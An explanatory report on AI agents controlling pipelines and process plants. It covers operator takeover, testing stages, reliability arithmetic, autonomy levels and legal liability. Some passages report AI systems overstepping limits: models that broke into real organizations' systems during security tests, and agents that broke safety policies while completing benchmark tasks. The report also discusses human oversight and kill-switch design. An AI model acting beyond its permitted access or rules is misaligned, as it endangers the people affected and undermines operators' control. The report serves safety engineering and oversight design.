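Manual operation is slow, though. CruxOCM says starting a pipeline can take hundreds of commands, and if SCADA is unavailable, an operator has to phone each one through to someone at a station. At two minutes a call, 500 commands would take one person almost 17 hours. A company that has reduced its staff because an agent handles start-ups may not have enough people to make or answer those calls.

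If a company suspects that hackers have tampered with its AI agent, it should be able to disconnect the agent and keep the pipeline running. That requires conventional controls that don't depend on the agent's computers, accounts or data. Otherwise the company has to choose, as Colonial did, between shutting down a working pipeline and running one that hackers might control.

### What staff know when they take over

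People who supervise reliable automation tend to lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link it to complacency and to attention that fades during long periods of monitoring. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports that when the automation fails, supervisors may struggle to find the cause and choose a response. *Human control of AI systems* gives the examples of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the crews could not work out in time what had gone wrong.

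The distance between a control room and its pipeline makes this worse. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns of a potentially hazardous delay while people who supervise self-driving vehicles from a call center work out what is happening. Control room staff are also far from the equipment they supervise, so they can't hear the compressor or smell the gas.

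There is much less evidence on how long pipeline staff would need to take over from an AI agent, and the closest experiments mostly measured other things. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group followed procedures on a screen, and another also had an AI panel that gave the likely cause of a fault before the alarm sounded. The researchers reported that AI support lowered perceived workload and improved awareness of the plant. But they did not remove the panel partway through, so the experiment doesn't show how people who rely on it would cope without it.

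*ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* put 11 people in charge of a simulated process and tracked their eyes as they dealt with disturbances. Those who succeeded typically checked the trend display, moved a control, then checked the trend again. The participants had just finished training and had read instructions naming the relevant readings and controls, but someone taking over from an agent at 3 a.m. first has to work out which readings matter. Eleven people are also too few to show how slow the slowest responses might be.

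The slowest responses matter most when deciding whether people can serve as a fallback, and researchers have measured these better in driving than in control rooms. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, steering automation failed without warning in a simulator. Response times depended on the severity of the failure and whether drivers had another mental task, and they varied both between drivers and for the same driver. The resulting model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Drivers respond within seconds, so their response times do not apply to control rooms, but the variation probably does, as the staff's very different responses at San Bruno suggest.

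Suppose an operator taking over from the AI needs one minute to notice the failure, five to understand it, three to confirm it with someone on site and one to act. The table compares those 10 minutes with earlier examples.

| Situation | Time before trouble | Can a person take over in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Gas section running 10 percent short, with 50 psi to spare | About 100 minutes | Yes |
| Gas packing into 50 miles of pipe, with 100 psi to spare | 20 minutes | Yes, unless the takeover takes twice as long |
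| Gas packing into 5 miles of pipe, with 100 psi to spare | 2 minutes | No |
| Oil valve closing too fast | Seconds | No |

For the last two, a person cannot be the fallback. The equipment needs an independent automatic trip, and the person's job begins after it acts. NERC found a high probability that automatic load shedding in response to low voltage would have confined the 2003 blackout to the Cleveland-Akron area. ERCOT's staff did save the Texas grid within minutes in 2021, but they were already managing the emergency themselves and did not have to take over control first. Zhang, Sun and colleagues would also keep language-model agents out of protection that has to act within milliseconds or seconds, because equipment that fast has to behave the same way every time.

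### Practicing without the agent

As an agent improves, operators find it harder to take over because they get less practice. Suppose a control room with five crews handles 100 unusual events a year, or 20 per crew. If an agent learns to handle 95 of them, each crew is left with an average of one a year, and it is likely to be one of the hardest. CISA warns that staff may lose manual skills and may lack the expertise to troubleshoot the AI.

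Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose an "unplug-the-agent" drill for the two highest levels of autonomy in their scheme. The company withdraws the agent and tests whether the staff on duty can do its work as quickly as it would have. For example, if the agent revises a plan every 15 minutes, the staff must produce a workable plan in 15 minutes. The researchers argue that the drills are necessary because the staff's loss of skill "appears in none of the agent's own metrics". The agent may perform excellently by those metrics for years while the staff become less able to replace it.

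US rules already require pipeline companies to test, at least once a year, a communication plan for operating manually. A drill for switching off the agent should go further. A company can start on a training simulator, then remove the agent from the live line at a quiet time, with conventional automation ready to hold the pressure. Later drills should be unannounced and include the conditions in which a failure would matter most, such as a cold evening with a compressor out of service. These later drills should run on the simulator, because removing a working controller from a stressed gas network could cause the emergency that the drill is meant to prepare for.

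The company should record how long the crew takes to describe the state of the line correctly, as well as whether the pressure stays within limits. On a gas line, the gas stored in the pipe (linepack) can keep the pressure within limits for an hour even if the crew's response is confused. The drill should also check the fallback setpoints, because settings that engineers chose two years earlier may no longer suit the line if the agent has been running it in new ways.

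A year without a failed drill is only modest evidence that staff can take over from the agent. A company that drills each of its five crews four times a year would run 20 drills. If crews had a 1 in 10 chance of failing each drill, the company would still have about a 12 percent chance of seeing no failures that year. When a crew does fail, the company should narrow the agent's authority until staff can take over again, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

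## Testing an AI agent and widening its authority in stages

Before a company gives an AI agent any authority over a pipeline, it needs evidence that the agent can use that authority safely. Companies usually start by testing the agent on a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, and give it more access to real equipment after each round of tests. A few process plants have run learned controllers in closed loop, but large pipeline companies still use AI mainly for advice.

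### From the simulator to the live line

Suppose an agent adjusts the outlet pressure of compressor stations on a gas line. Engineers run it on a simulator through ordinary days and through faults such as a compressor trip, a stuck valve or a drifting sensor. They should set the pass mark beforehand, for example that the pressure stays within its limits in every run, however well the agent does on average. Passing every run shows only that the agent can control the simulator. If the agent also trained there, it may depend on the simulator's errors, and more tests on the same software won't expose them. A second simulator, built by different engineers from different data, would reveal some of them.

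Replaying past readings tests the agent on real data, including its gaps and noise, and lets engineers choose days when something went wrong. The agent fails if its commands would have made a known incident worse. But the recorded readings don't change in response to the agent's commands. For example, staff may have waited an hour while pressure fell, when the agent would have raised a setpoint at once. The recorded pressure keeps falling after the agent's command, so the agent commands more increases. The replay is therefore a fair test of only the first command. To judge the later ones, engineers need a simulator that starts from the recorded conditions.

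In shadow mode, the agent runs on live readings but its commands aren't sent. This exposes late data, dropped connections and calculations that take too long. The agent passes if its commands are ready in time, stay within limits and make sense to experienced staff. The hotel valve controller and the Chinese gas network controller described earlier both reached about this stage. Shadow mode can't show whether the agent's commands would have worked, because only the staff's commands reach the pipe.

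A software setting is not enough to keep test commands away from live equipment. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. This happened because the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. A pipeline agent on a test bench should have no physical route to the controls. In shadow mode, the agent can receive readings through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction.

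The advisory stage is the first in which the agent's suggestions can affect the pipeline. The agent passes if the pressure after each change matches its prediction and staff had good reasons for accepting or rejecting its suggestions. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence on its own, because staff who accept everything may have stopped checking. This stage also can't show what would happen if nobody caught the bad suggestions.

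Closed-loop operation should begin with a small operating envelope, perhaps one station and 10 psi either side of the usual setpoint, when extra staff are on duty. The agent fails this stage if the filter often blocks its commands or staff often have to take over. A bad agent can still pass, because the tight limits prevent most of the harm it could do. Months of good behavior within 10 psi are also weak evidence of how the agent would behave within 50, so each widening needs its own simulator tests.

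### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The best-documented live case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR in April 2022, runs the plant, and Yokogawa supplied the learned controller. Nearly all the public information comes from these companies. The fullest account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, is Yokogawa-sponsored coverage of a talk at a Yokogawa conference.

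Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance, and conventional automation had not worked. ENEOS chose this column for that reason and left alone the controls that already worked well.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then replayed past operating data to see what the controller did when problems occurred. They also used live data to check whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. They retrained the controller if its behavior was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations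 and typed the ones they accepted into the control system themselves.

The controller moved the valves directly only after that. Fixed rules limited its commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

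The operators were less comfortable than that record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, even after six months of review. A count of takeovers leaves out those calls. The operators later came to trust the AI, and the staff say they have learned from its unusual moves. Operators who think an agent is doing something dangerous should also be able to stop it without phoning anyone.

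Over the following year, the controller coped with daily changes in the raw material and outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. It used about 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS.

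It is less clear how long any one version has been running. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later case study, the company describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and says that staff were working on another. Both accounts could be true if the old model still worked when engineers replaced it. The 35-day run probably tested a different version from the one that followed, and the four-year record may cover several versions.

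This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a difficult live process for years, but much weaker evidence about pipelines. The controller operates two valves and keeps one liquid level within about 5 percent of its target. If it does badly, operators can take over and the plant may lose some product. An agent on a gas network operates many more valves, and a mistake can cut off a city's gas.

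### Results and announcements elsewhere

Several coordinated Yokogawa AI agents also control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, checked them, and introduced them in three phases. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that the unit initially used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement also reports that operators intervened much less often, but it doesn't give the number of interventions or limit violations.

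*Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (MEED, 2026) reports that Aramco's general policy is to let agents act autonomously within guardrails, which include keeping a human in the loop. The Fadhili agents control the unit directly, so the human there presumably supervises them rather than approving each command.

The figures from Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, are further from being results because they are projections. Borouge completed a proof of concept with the automation company Honeywell in a live plant. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports a "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, reduce downtime by 20 percent and cut operating costs by up to 15 percent.

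Honeywell (2026) launched the product behind the project in June 2026. The product recommends actions and takes some itself. The company said that in several pilots it predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead, which would help an operator who needs 10 minutes to take over. But Honeywell did not say how often the product predicted an alarm that never came. Borouge was still assessing whether to use the technology more widely.

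PipeChina, the state company that runs China's main oil and gas pipelines, plans to reach autonomous control in stages. *Path planning and implementation practice for intelligent regulation* (Sun, Shen and Lyu, 2025) describes four stages of capability: better basic automation, awareness of the network's condition, decision-making, and autonomous control. Two supporting stages cover standards and a shared software platform. The planners drew on experience from the power grid. They also drafted a company standard for grading how intelligent a pipeline's control is and sent it out for comment.

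The results so far come from decision-support tools on the China–Russia East gas pipeline. In 2024 these tools saved 1.6 percent of the energy used across the line and raised compressor efficiency at one station by 0.3 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that the plan is feasible. The results support that conclusion for the advisory part, but the pilot did not test autonomous control.

Learned controllers are also becoming easier to buy. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be a standard part of its main plant control system from November 19, 2026. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months from its start to the end of the 35-day run. Operators who get the software with their control system may be tempted to skip much of that work.

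### What a clean record proves

Four years without a failure sounds conclusive, but the arithmetic is less generous. Suppose failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in N hours is e^(−λN). This falls to 5 percent when λN is about 3, so after N hours without a failure,

95 percent upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / N

For the 840-hour run at Yokkaichi, the limit is 3.6 failures per 1,000 hours, or one every 12 days. Four years (35,040 hours) without a failure lowers the limit to 8.6 failures per 100,000 hours, or about one every 16 months. The controller may be far more reliable than that, but one that failed every 16 months on average would still have a 1 in 20 chance of running for four years without a failure.

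For a safety function that works continuously, the loosest standard target (SIL 1) is fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this by operation alone takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the time to 54 years. The Yokkaichi controller is not a safety function and doesn't have to meet this target, but the calculation shows why its record would not justify removing the interlocks.

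Ten identical controllers could together collect 34 years of experience in less than four years if they all ran the same version under similar conditions. Engineers would have to restart the count after a significant change to the model.

For an agent that acts only occasionally, the number of decisions matters more than the number of hours. If the operators at Yokkaichi reviewed a recommendation every 15 minutes for six months, they reviewed about 17,500. If none was dangerous, the same formula puts the upper limit on the rate of dangerous recommendations at about 1 in 5,800. TC Energy's compressor tool, at about nine completed recommendations a month, would produce about 54 in six months, for an upper limit of 1 in 18. Both limits are too low, because consecutive decisions on a calm afternoon are nearly the same decision. Even so, promoting every agent after six months of advisory use would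 mean promoting some on hundreds of times less evidence than others.

Adding independent protection strengthens the safety case much faster than waiting for more operating hours. Suppose the controller has a backup protection system that fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and no single fault can disable both. The upper limit of 8.6 controller failures in 100,000 hours then becomes an upper limit of 8.6 accidents in 10 million hours, or about one in 130 years. Technicians can also test the protection directly by applying pressure to its sensor and checking that the valve closes.

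### Emergencies that never came up

The 3/N formula also holds only if the coming hours resemble the past ones. If a type of emergency happens once in ten years on average, a four-year record has about a two in three chance of containing none. A record without one provides almost no evidence of how the agent would handle it.

An agent would have to handle about 300 of these emergencies without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 100. At one emergency every ten years, that would take 3,000 years on a live line. A simulator might run 300 in a day, so stress tests have to supply most of the evidence about emergencies.

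A large number of simulated cases can be misleading, though, if they leave out combined faults. Three hundred versions of a compressor trip don't show what happens if the compressor trips while a sensor is broken and commands are arriving late. Combined faults like these made the Chinese gas network controller more than four times slower to recover. Engineers should search for failures by varying the timing and severity of faults until the agent breaks a limit. If the agent can't cope with losing a second compressor, for example, the envelope can require it to hand over control whenever one is already down. The simulator may also be least accurate in extreme conditions, where engineers have the least real data to check it against.

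The survey in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found that most tests of language-model agents for power grids use standard test networks and selected tasks, which don't fully cover corrupted readings, out-of-date network maps or failed software tools. GAIA, one of the systems surveyed, advises power dispatchers. In rare events, its advice could be correct but late, or not urgent enough. The survey also describes a drone benchmark on which leading models scored at least 95 percent for completing missions and for following safety rules, but their performance fell by 30 to 40 percent when the communications network was unreliable.

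### Six levels of autonomy

Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose six levels of autonomy for language-model agents in energy systems. Each level lets the agent do more and requires a different kind of evidence.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing, because the company doesn't use one | None |
| A1, read-only | Look up information within a set range | Every item has a recorded source, and engineers can replay the agent's work |
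| A2, advisory | Propose solutions to approved kinds of problem | Engineers can explain why staff accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Propose relaxing certain approved limits, without acting on it | In rare conditions, its choices reflect which limits matter most physically |
| A4, bounded loop | Act within an envelope and commit a set amount of capacity | Every step stays within limits, and no two commitments conflict |
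| A5, supervised | Use all these powers under supervision | Records of takeover drills across rare conditions |

An agent presumably needs the evidence in each row before it reaches that row's level, because no level comes after A5. To reach A4, an agent would have to demonstrate safe sequences of actions on a simulator, or with staff carrying out each step.

The scheme's most useful feature is that it bases promotion on rare conditions rather than hours of operation. But it gives no numbers, so a company could decide that three drills are enough. By the 3/N formula, the company would need about 60 successful exercises in a row to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 20.

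A single agent may also need different authority for different tasks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues give three considerations: how much information the decision draws from different parts of the system, how hard a mistake would be to reverse, and how much time a person has to react. A pipeline agent might change a compressor setpoint alone, since it can reverse the change, but need approval to cut off supply to a factory.

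### When to test again

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compare an agent's autonomy to the setting on a protective device, which engineers recheck when the equipment around it changes. They would revalidate an agent whenever its memory or tools change, because the changed agent is not the one that passed the tests.

Retesting a learned controller after a change is fairly simple. Its behavior stays fixed until engineers retrain it, and the new version can go back through the simulator, replay and shadow mode. A language-model agent can change in more ways. The supplier may update the underlying model, or someone may edit the agent's instructions or add documents to its database. If the agent saves notes from every shift, its memory changes daily, which is too often to repeat months of tests after each change. A workable compromise is to freeze the memory that affects its decisions, collect proposed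 additions in a separate file, and test and approve them in batches.

A new tool can add more risk than it seems to. An agent that can read storage levels and draft emails can do little harm, but if it can also send the emails, it can promise gas to a customer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore want companies to authorize what a set of tools can do together, instead of approving each tool separately.

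After a change to the pipeline, a company should also test the agent on the new layout before restarting it, even if the software stays the same. The new terminal at Bellingham and the abandoned main in the Merrimack Valley both made existing automatic equipment dangerous. Yokogawa reported that its controller still worked after changes to the plant, which is encouraging, but another controller might not. The company should keep the last approved version ready. The staff at Yokkaichi planned to return to their current model if its replacement didn't work.

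### What to measure

An agent's success rate can include tasks it completed by breaking safety rules. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a benchmark in which AI agents used business websites. The agents completed 24.3 percent of their tasks, but only 15.0 percent without breaking a safety policy, so they broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed. A pipeline agent could similarly deliver the right amount of gas but exceed a pressure limit while doing so. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend also measuring unsafe actions, the severity of violations, behavior in rare events and how people override the agent.

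Engineers should count every unsafe action the agent attempts, including those the filter blocks. If the agent sends 1,000 commands and the filter blocks the 20 dangerous ones, no dangerous command reaches the pipeline, but the agent's rate of unsafe actions is still 2 percent. That rate determines how often the protections have to work.

As with the Chinese gas network controller, counting violations is not enough, so the company should also record the highest pressure and how long it lasted. For rare events, the company should report the worst outcome of each scenario, because an average over 300 runs can obscure a single run in which the pipe burst.

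Overrides are harder to interpret. If staff take over from the agent less often each month, the agent may be improving or the staff may be paying less attention. The company can check by inserting a few bad suggestions into simulator training sessions and counting how many the staff catch. If staff miss more of them as overrides fall, the company should not treat the decline as a reason to give the agent more authority.

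## Who answers for an automatic control action

Suppose a gas pipeline company lets an AI agent close a mainline valve when it detects a rupture. One day in January, the agent's supplier installs a software update remotely. Two nights later the temperature plunges, thousands of furnaces come on at once, and the updated agent wrongly classifies the falling pressure as a rupture. A message on the control room screen gives 40 seconds' notice that the valve will close unless someone objects. The employee on duty is on the phone about a compressor and does not respond. The closure cuts off a factory and 10,000 homes. Restoring the gas takes more than three days, and a resident dies of cold.

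"Who is responsible for this closure?" can mean who authorized it, who had to comply with safety rules, who pays for the harm, or who can be punished, and the answers can differ.

### Permission for an action, permission for a goal

The company formally authorized the closure, because a manager had approved an operating envelope that included that valve. But the manager approved the agent as it behaved before the update. The supplier's update changed when the agent would use that permission, and nobody at the company decided to accept the change.

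The employee did not meaningfully authorize it either. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it can act, from a human "on the loop", who can only interrupt. The employee was on the loop, because the system gave 40 seconds' notice and took silence as consent. The operator in the earlier example needed 10 minutes to take over from an agent, 15 times as long as this notice.

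Zhang, Sun and colleagues trace the problem to energy companies' practice of authorizing individual actions, such as an order, a switching step or a setting. This practice suits conventional software and learned controllers, which stay fixed until engineers change them. But a language-model agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself, so a company could approve every action on a list without approving the plan that combines them.

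They propose authorizing the goal in a form that people can review. The permission would specify the kinds of problem the agent may work on, the limits it may relax, the envelope that every step must stay within, and the capacity it may promise to others. For the valve in the example, the permission might let the agent isolate a suspected rupture only if a separate instrument also shows a rapid pressure drop, and forbid the agent from relaxing that condition. That would probably have prevented the January closure.

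The proposal is untested, and it makes the agent sound more unusual than it is, since companies have always given control room staff goals and trusted them to choose the steps. But a company trains those people, can question them afterward, and doesn't expect a supplier's update to change their judgment overnight. The proposal is useful for simpler agents too, because permission to close a valve doesn't specify how much evidence of a rupture is enough, even when closing the valve is all the agent can do.

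### What US control room rules require

US pipeline safety rules make the pipeline company responsible for compliance. The control room rules place no direct duties on the supplier. PHMSA introduced these rules in *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009) to deal with fatigue, unclear roles, poorly managed alarms and similar problems. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Roles and Responsibilities* shows that the gas rule (49 CFR 192.631) and the rule for oil and other liquids (49 CFR 195.446) have the same ten headings. Both rules apply even if the control room is in a different state from the pipeline, according to PHMSA's *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018).

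Some gas companies are exempt from most of the rule. *Control Room Management* (Herrin, 2016), a presentation for the Texas pipeline regulator, lists distributors with fewer than 250,000 service connections and operators of transmission lines without a compressor station. These companies must still manage fatigue and keep certain records. Oil pipelines have no such exemptions.

Several parts of the liquids rule, in eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, bear on an agent's actions. The company must define what its control room staff may decide and do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and check at least once a year that their workload leaves them "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". The gas rule has a matching workload requirement, which a regulator could reasonably cite if the company in the example had never checked whether a person could assess a rupture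 warning in 40 seconds.

The update is harder to fit into the rule. Companies must involve control room representatives when planning "physical changes to pipeline equipment or configuration", and must check displays against field equipment after certain changes to the displays or the equipment. An update that changes only how an agent interprets pressure readings makes no physical change to equipment and may not affect any display. The rule also requires companies to follow an industry standard on managing change, which could cover more, but a company would be unwise to assume that such updates are exempt. It could treat every update to an agent as a change that needs the control room's approval.

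The rule is also written for human decision-makers. Companies must define the roles and qualifications of "others who have the authority to direct or supersede" the technical actions of control room staff. An agent that closes a valve unless someone stops it nearly fits that description, but "qualifications" suggests a person. Under federal definitions, a controller is a qualified individual with authority and accountability for remote operations, so an agent can't be one.

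Read literally, the rule covers companies that have a controller working in a control room, so it might not cover a pipeline that an agent runs with nobody in the room. PHMSA would probably resist that reading, and its other safety rules would still apply. But the law should not give a company fewer control room duties because it has replaced its controllers with an agent.

The control room rule does not mention AI, and PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026), which tracks safety rules that Congress has ordered, includes none on AI or control rooms. The Senate passed a bill to renew the pipeline safety program on April 29, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025*. A House committee approved a separate renewal bill 41 to 8 in July (Picon, 2026, *Bipartisan pipeline safety bill clears House panel*). Neither the Senate bill nor the substitute text drafted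 for the House committee has a section on AI.

### Fines and a new valve crime

Both bills would raise the maximum civil penalties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the Pipeline Safety Act of 2025* lists the current figures and the Senate's proposal, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9338* (2026) lists the House figures.

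| | One violation | A related series of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Current maximum | $272,926 | $2,729,245 |
| House text | $341,200 | $3,412,000 |
| Senate bill | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |

The current maximums date from December 2024. Agencies normally adjust them for inflation every year, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustments because some of the price data was missing, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

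These amounts are small compared with the cost of a major accident, though PHMSA can add together penalties for unrelated violations. The penalties' effect also depends on enforcement, which the Trump administration is cutting, according to an October 2026 article in Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental group's news site (*As nearly 4,000 miles of new gas pipelines roll across Texas*).

The House text would also set a prison sentence of up to 10 years for anyone who knowingly and willfully disrupts a pipeline through the "unauthorized or unplanned turning or manipulation of a valve". The offense seems aimed at sabotage, and it would cover a hacker who used an agent to close a valve. It would not cover the January closure, because nobody intended to disrupt the line. However, "unplanned" is a poor word to use because staff sometimes have to close a valve at once, and an employee overriding an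 agent by hand should not have to wonder whether a prosecutor would call the disruption willful.

The House text would also set up a confidential system for sharing safety information, which could help companies learn from near misses. The government could not use that information for enforcement. A company could report that an update had made its agent misclassify a cold night, and others using the same product could check theirs before winter. Participation would be voluntary, so the companies with the worst results might not take part.

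### Grid operators' duties

Electricity companies have stricter personnel rules than pipeline companies, which qualify their own control room staff. Under NERC's mandatory standards, the people who run the transmission grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, which requires an exam. A company that operates part of the transmission grid must also act to keep that part reliable, and it keeps this duty if it uses an agent.

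The penalties are larger too. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* gives a maximum of $1,584,648 per violation per day under the part of the Federal Power Act that covers grid reliability, almost six times PHMSA's figure for one violation. The same maximum applies under the Natural Gas Act, which covers interstate pipelines' rates and service rather than their safety. A pipeline company whose agent cuts off customers could therefore face both PHMSA, over how it ran the control room, and FERC, over whether it broke its terms of service.

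NERC's standards fit AI agents no better than the pipeline rules do. NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel, so its rules on giving such instructions and confirming that the recipient understood them don't clearly cover a switching command from software. NERC has produced only unenforceable guidance and discussion papers on AI in grid control rooms. Its forthcoming standards for computing loads cover data centers as users of electricity, not AI that operates the grid.

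### Who pays in the United States

Civil penalties go to the government, so people who lost their heat would have to seek compensation under state law. They could argue that the company was negligent because it accepted the update without testing it and relied on a 40-second warning. But utilities' terms of service often limit what they owe for an interruption, and courts don't always recognize a duty to keep supplying energy. After the 2021 Texas blackout, a state appeals court held that power generators owed retail customers no such duty.

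Claims are easier to win when gas does direct damage. Columbia Gas agreed to pay $143 million to settle a class action over the Merrimack Valley fires. If an agent raised the gas pressure and caused a fire that burned down a house, the owner would probably have a much stronger claim than someone whose house lost heat.

The supplier might pay for part of the loss, but states differ on whether software counts as a product under strict product liability. The contract between the supplier and the pipeline company may matter more. Suppose the closure costs the company $20 million, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $500,000. The company then bears $19.5 million of the loss, even if the update caused all of it. A better contract would let the company refuse or delay updates, require the supplier to describe changes in the agent's behavior, and give the company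 access to the supplier's records after an accident.

Insurance may not cover the damage an AI agent causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Such an exclusion might apply if a language-model agent closed a valve in error, but probably not if a learned controller made the same mistake.

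### Criminal cases after three pipeline accidents

Criminal liability under the federal pipeline safety law generally requires a knowing and willful violation. Failing to answer a warning within 40 seconds falls far short of that standard. The most likely defendant in the January case would be a company that knew about the danger and continued anyway.

That was roughly the basis of the case against Columbia Gas after the Merrimack Valley explosions. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 and admitted that it had recklessly disregarded a known risk involving the sensing lines at its regulator stations, which it had warned about in 2015. It paid a fine of about $53 million, twice its profit from a pipe-replacement program. Its parent, NiSource, avoided prosecution by agreeing to sell the Massachusetts business and give up any profit from the sale.

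After the San Bruno pipeline explosion, a federal jury convicted PG&E in 2016 of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The judge fined the company $3 million, the legal maximum, and ordered 10,000 hours of community service and five years' probation with an outside monitor. The safety convictions concerned the company's records and its assessment of old pipes, not the false pressure readings or the confusion in the control room. California's utility regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty.

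Prosecutors charged no individual employees in either case, but they did charge employees after Bellingham, where the pipeline's owner and operator also pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced an Olympic vice president to six months in prison, a control center supervisor to 30 days in jail, and the control room operator on duty to a year of probation.

These cases suggest that a company runs its greatest legal risk when it ignores a written warning. Suppose the agent had logged six false rupture detections between the update and the closure, and a manager had read the log and left the agent running. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against the company, and perhaps the manager, than if the January error had been the first. A company that kept fewer logs to avoid this risk would be unable to show that it had acted properly.

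### Europe's rules for high-risk AI

European Union law gives the supplier direct safety duties. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of gas, electricity, water or heating. In Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, a safety component is a part whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure.

An agent that can shut a mainline valve to isolate a rupture is almost certainly a safety component, while one that only suggests ways to save compressor fuel probably isn't. It is harder to classify an agent that changes pressure setpoints to save fuel while separate trips guard the limits, because saving fuel isn't a safety function but a bad setpoint can still endanger people. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure or people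 but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, so a supplier could argue that an ordinary controller falls outside the category.

The list includes gas but not oil, so an agent running a crude oil pipeline is not high-risk under this heading. Leaving out oil is hard to justify on safety grounds, because closing the wrong valve can do more immediate damage to an oil line than to a gas line. AI in a pump or other equipment on an oil pipeline could still be high-risk under separate provisions for regulated products.

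The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for energy supply from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so a large software update could bring an old agent under the rules.

The Act then divides the work between the supplier, which it calls the provider, and the user, which it calls the deployer.

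| Supplier | Pipeline company using the agent |
|---|---|
| Manage the risks and test the agent before selling it | Follow the supplier's instructions |
| Design it so that people can oversee and stop it | Give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Make the agent record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Watch for problems after the sale and report serious incidents | Monitor the agent, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and tell the supplier |

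A pipeline company that builds its own agent has the supplier's duties as well as its own. A company that buys an agent can also take on the supplier's duties if it changes the agent substantially or uses it for a new, high-risk purpose, such as giving a fuel-saving tool control of emergency valves.

The Act allows fully automatic operation, but people must be able to oversee the agent effectively. A 40-second window to object would satisfy that requirement only in form if the employee needed several minutes to find out whether the pipe had broken.

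### Product liability without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, lets injured people claim compensation. It covers products, including software and AI, that suppliers put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from an update, or a missing update, under the maker's control. In a European version of the January closure, the supplier could not escape liability by showing that the agent had worked perfectly until Tuesday. An agent sold in 2025, though, would come under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Lawyers could also argue about whether a major update made the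 agent a new product.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, such as a house flooded after its water pipes froze. It doesn't cover the factory's lost production or damage to property used only for business. The dead resident's family could claim from the supplier. They could use the directive against the pipeline company only if it had made or substantially modified the agent. Otherwise, they would need another basis in national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier.

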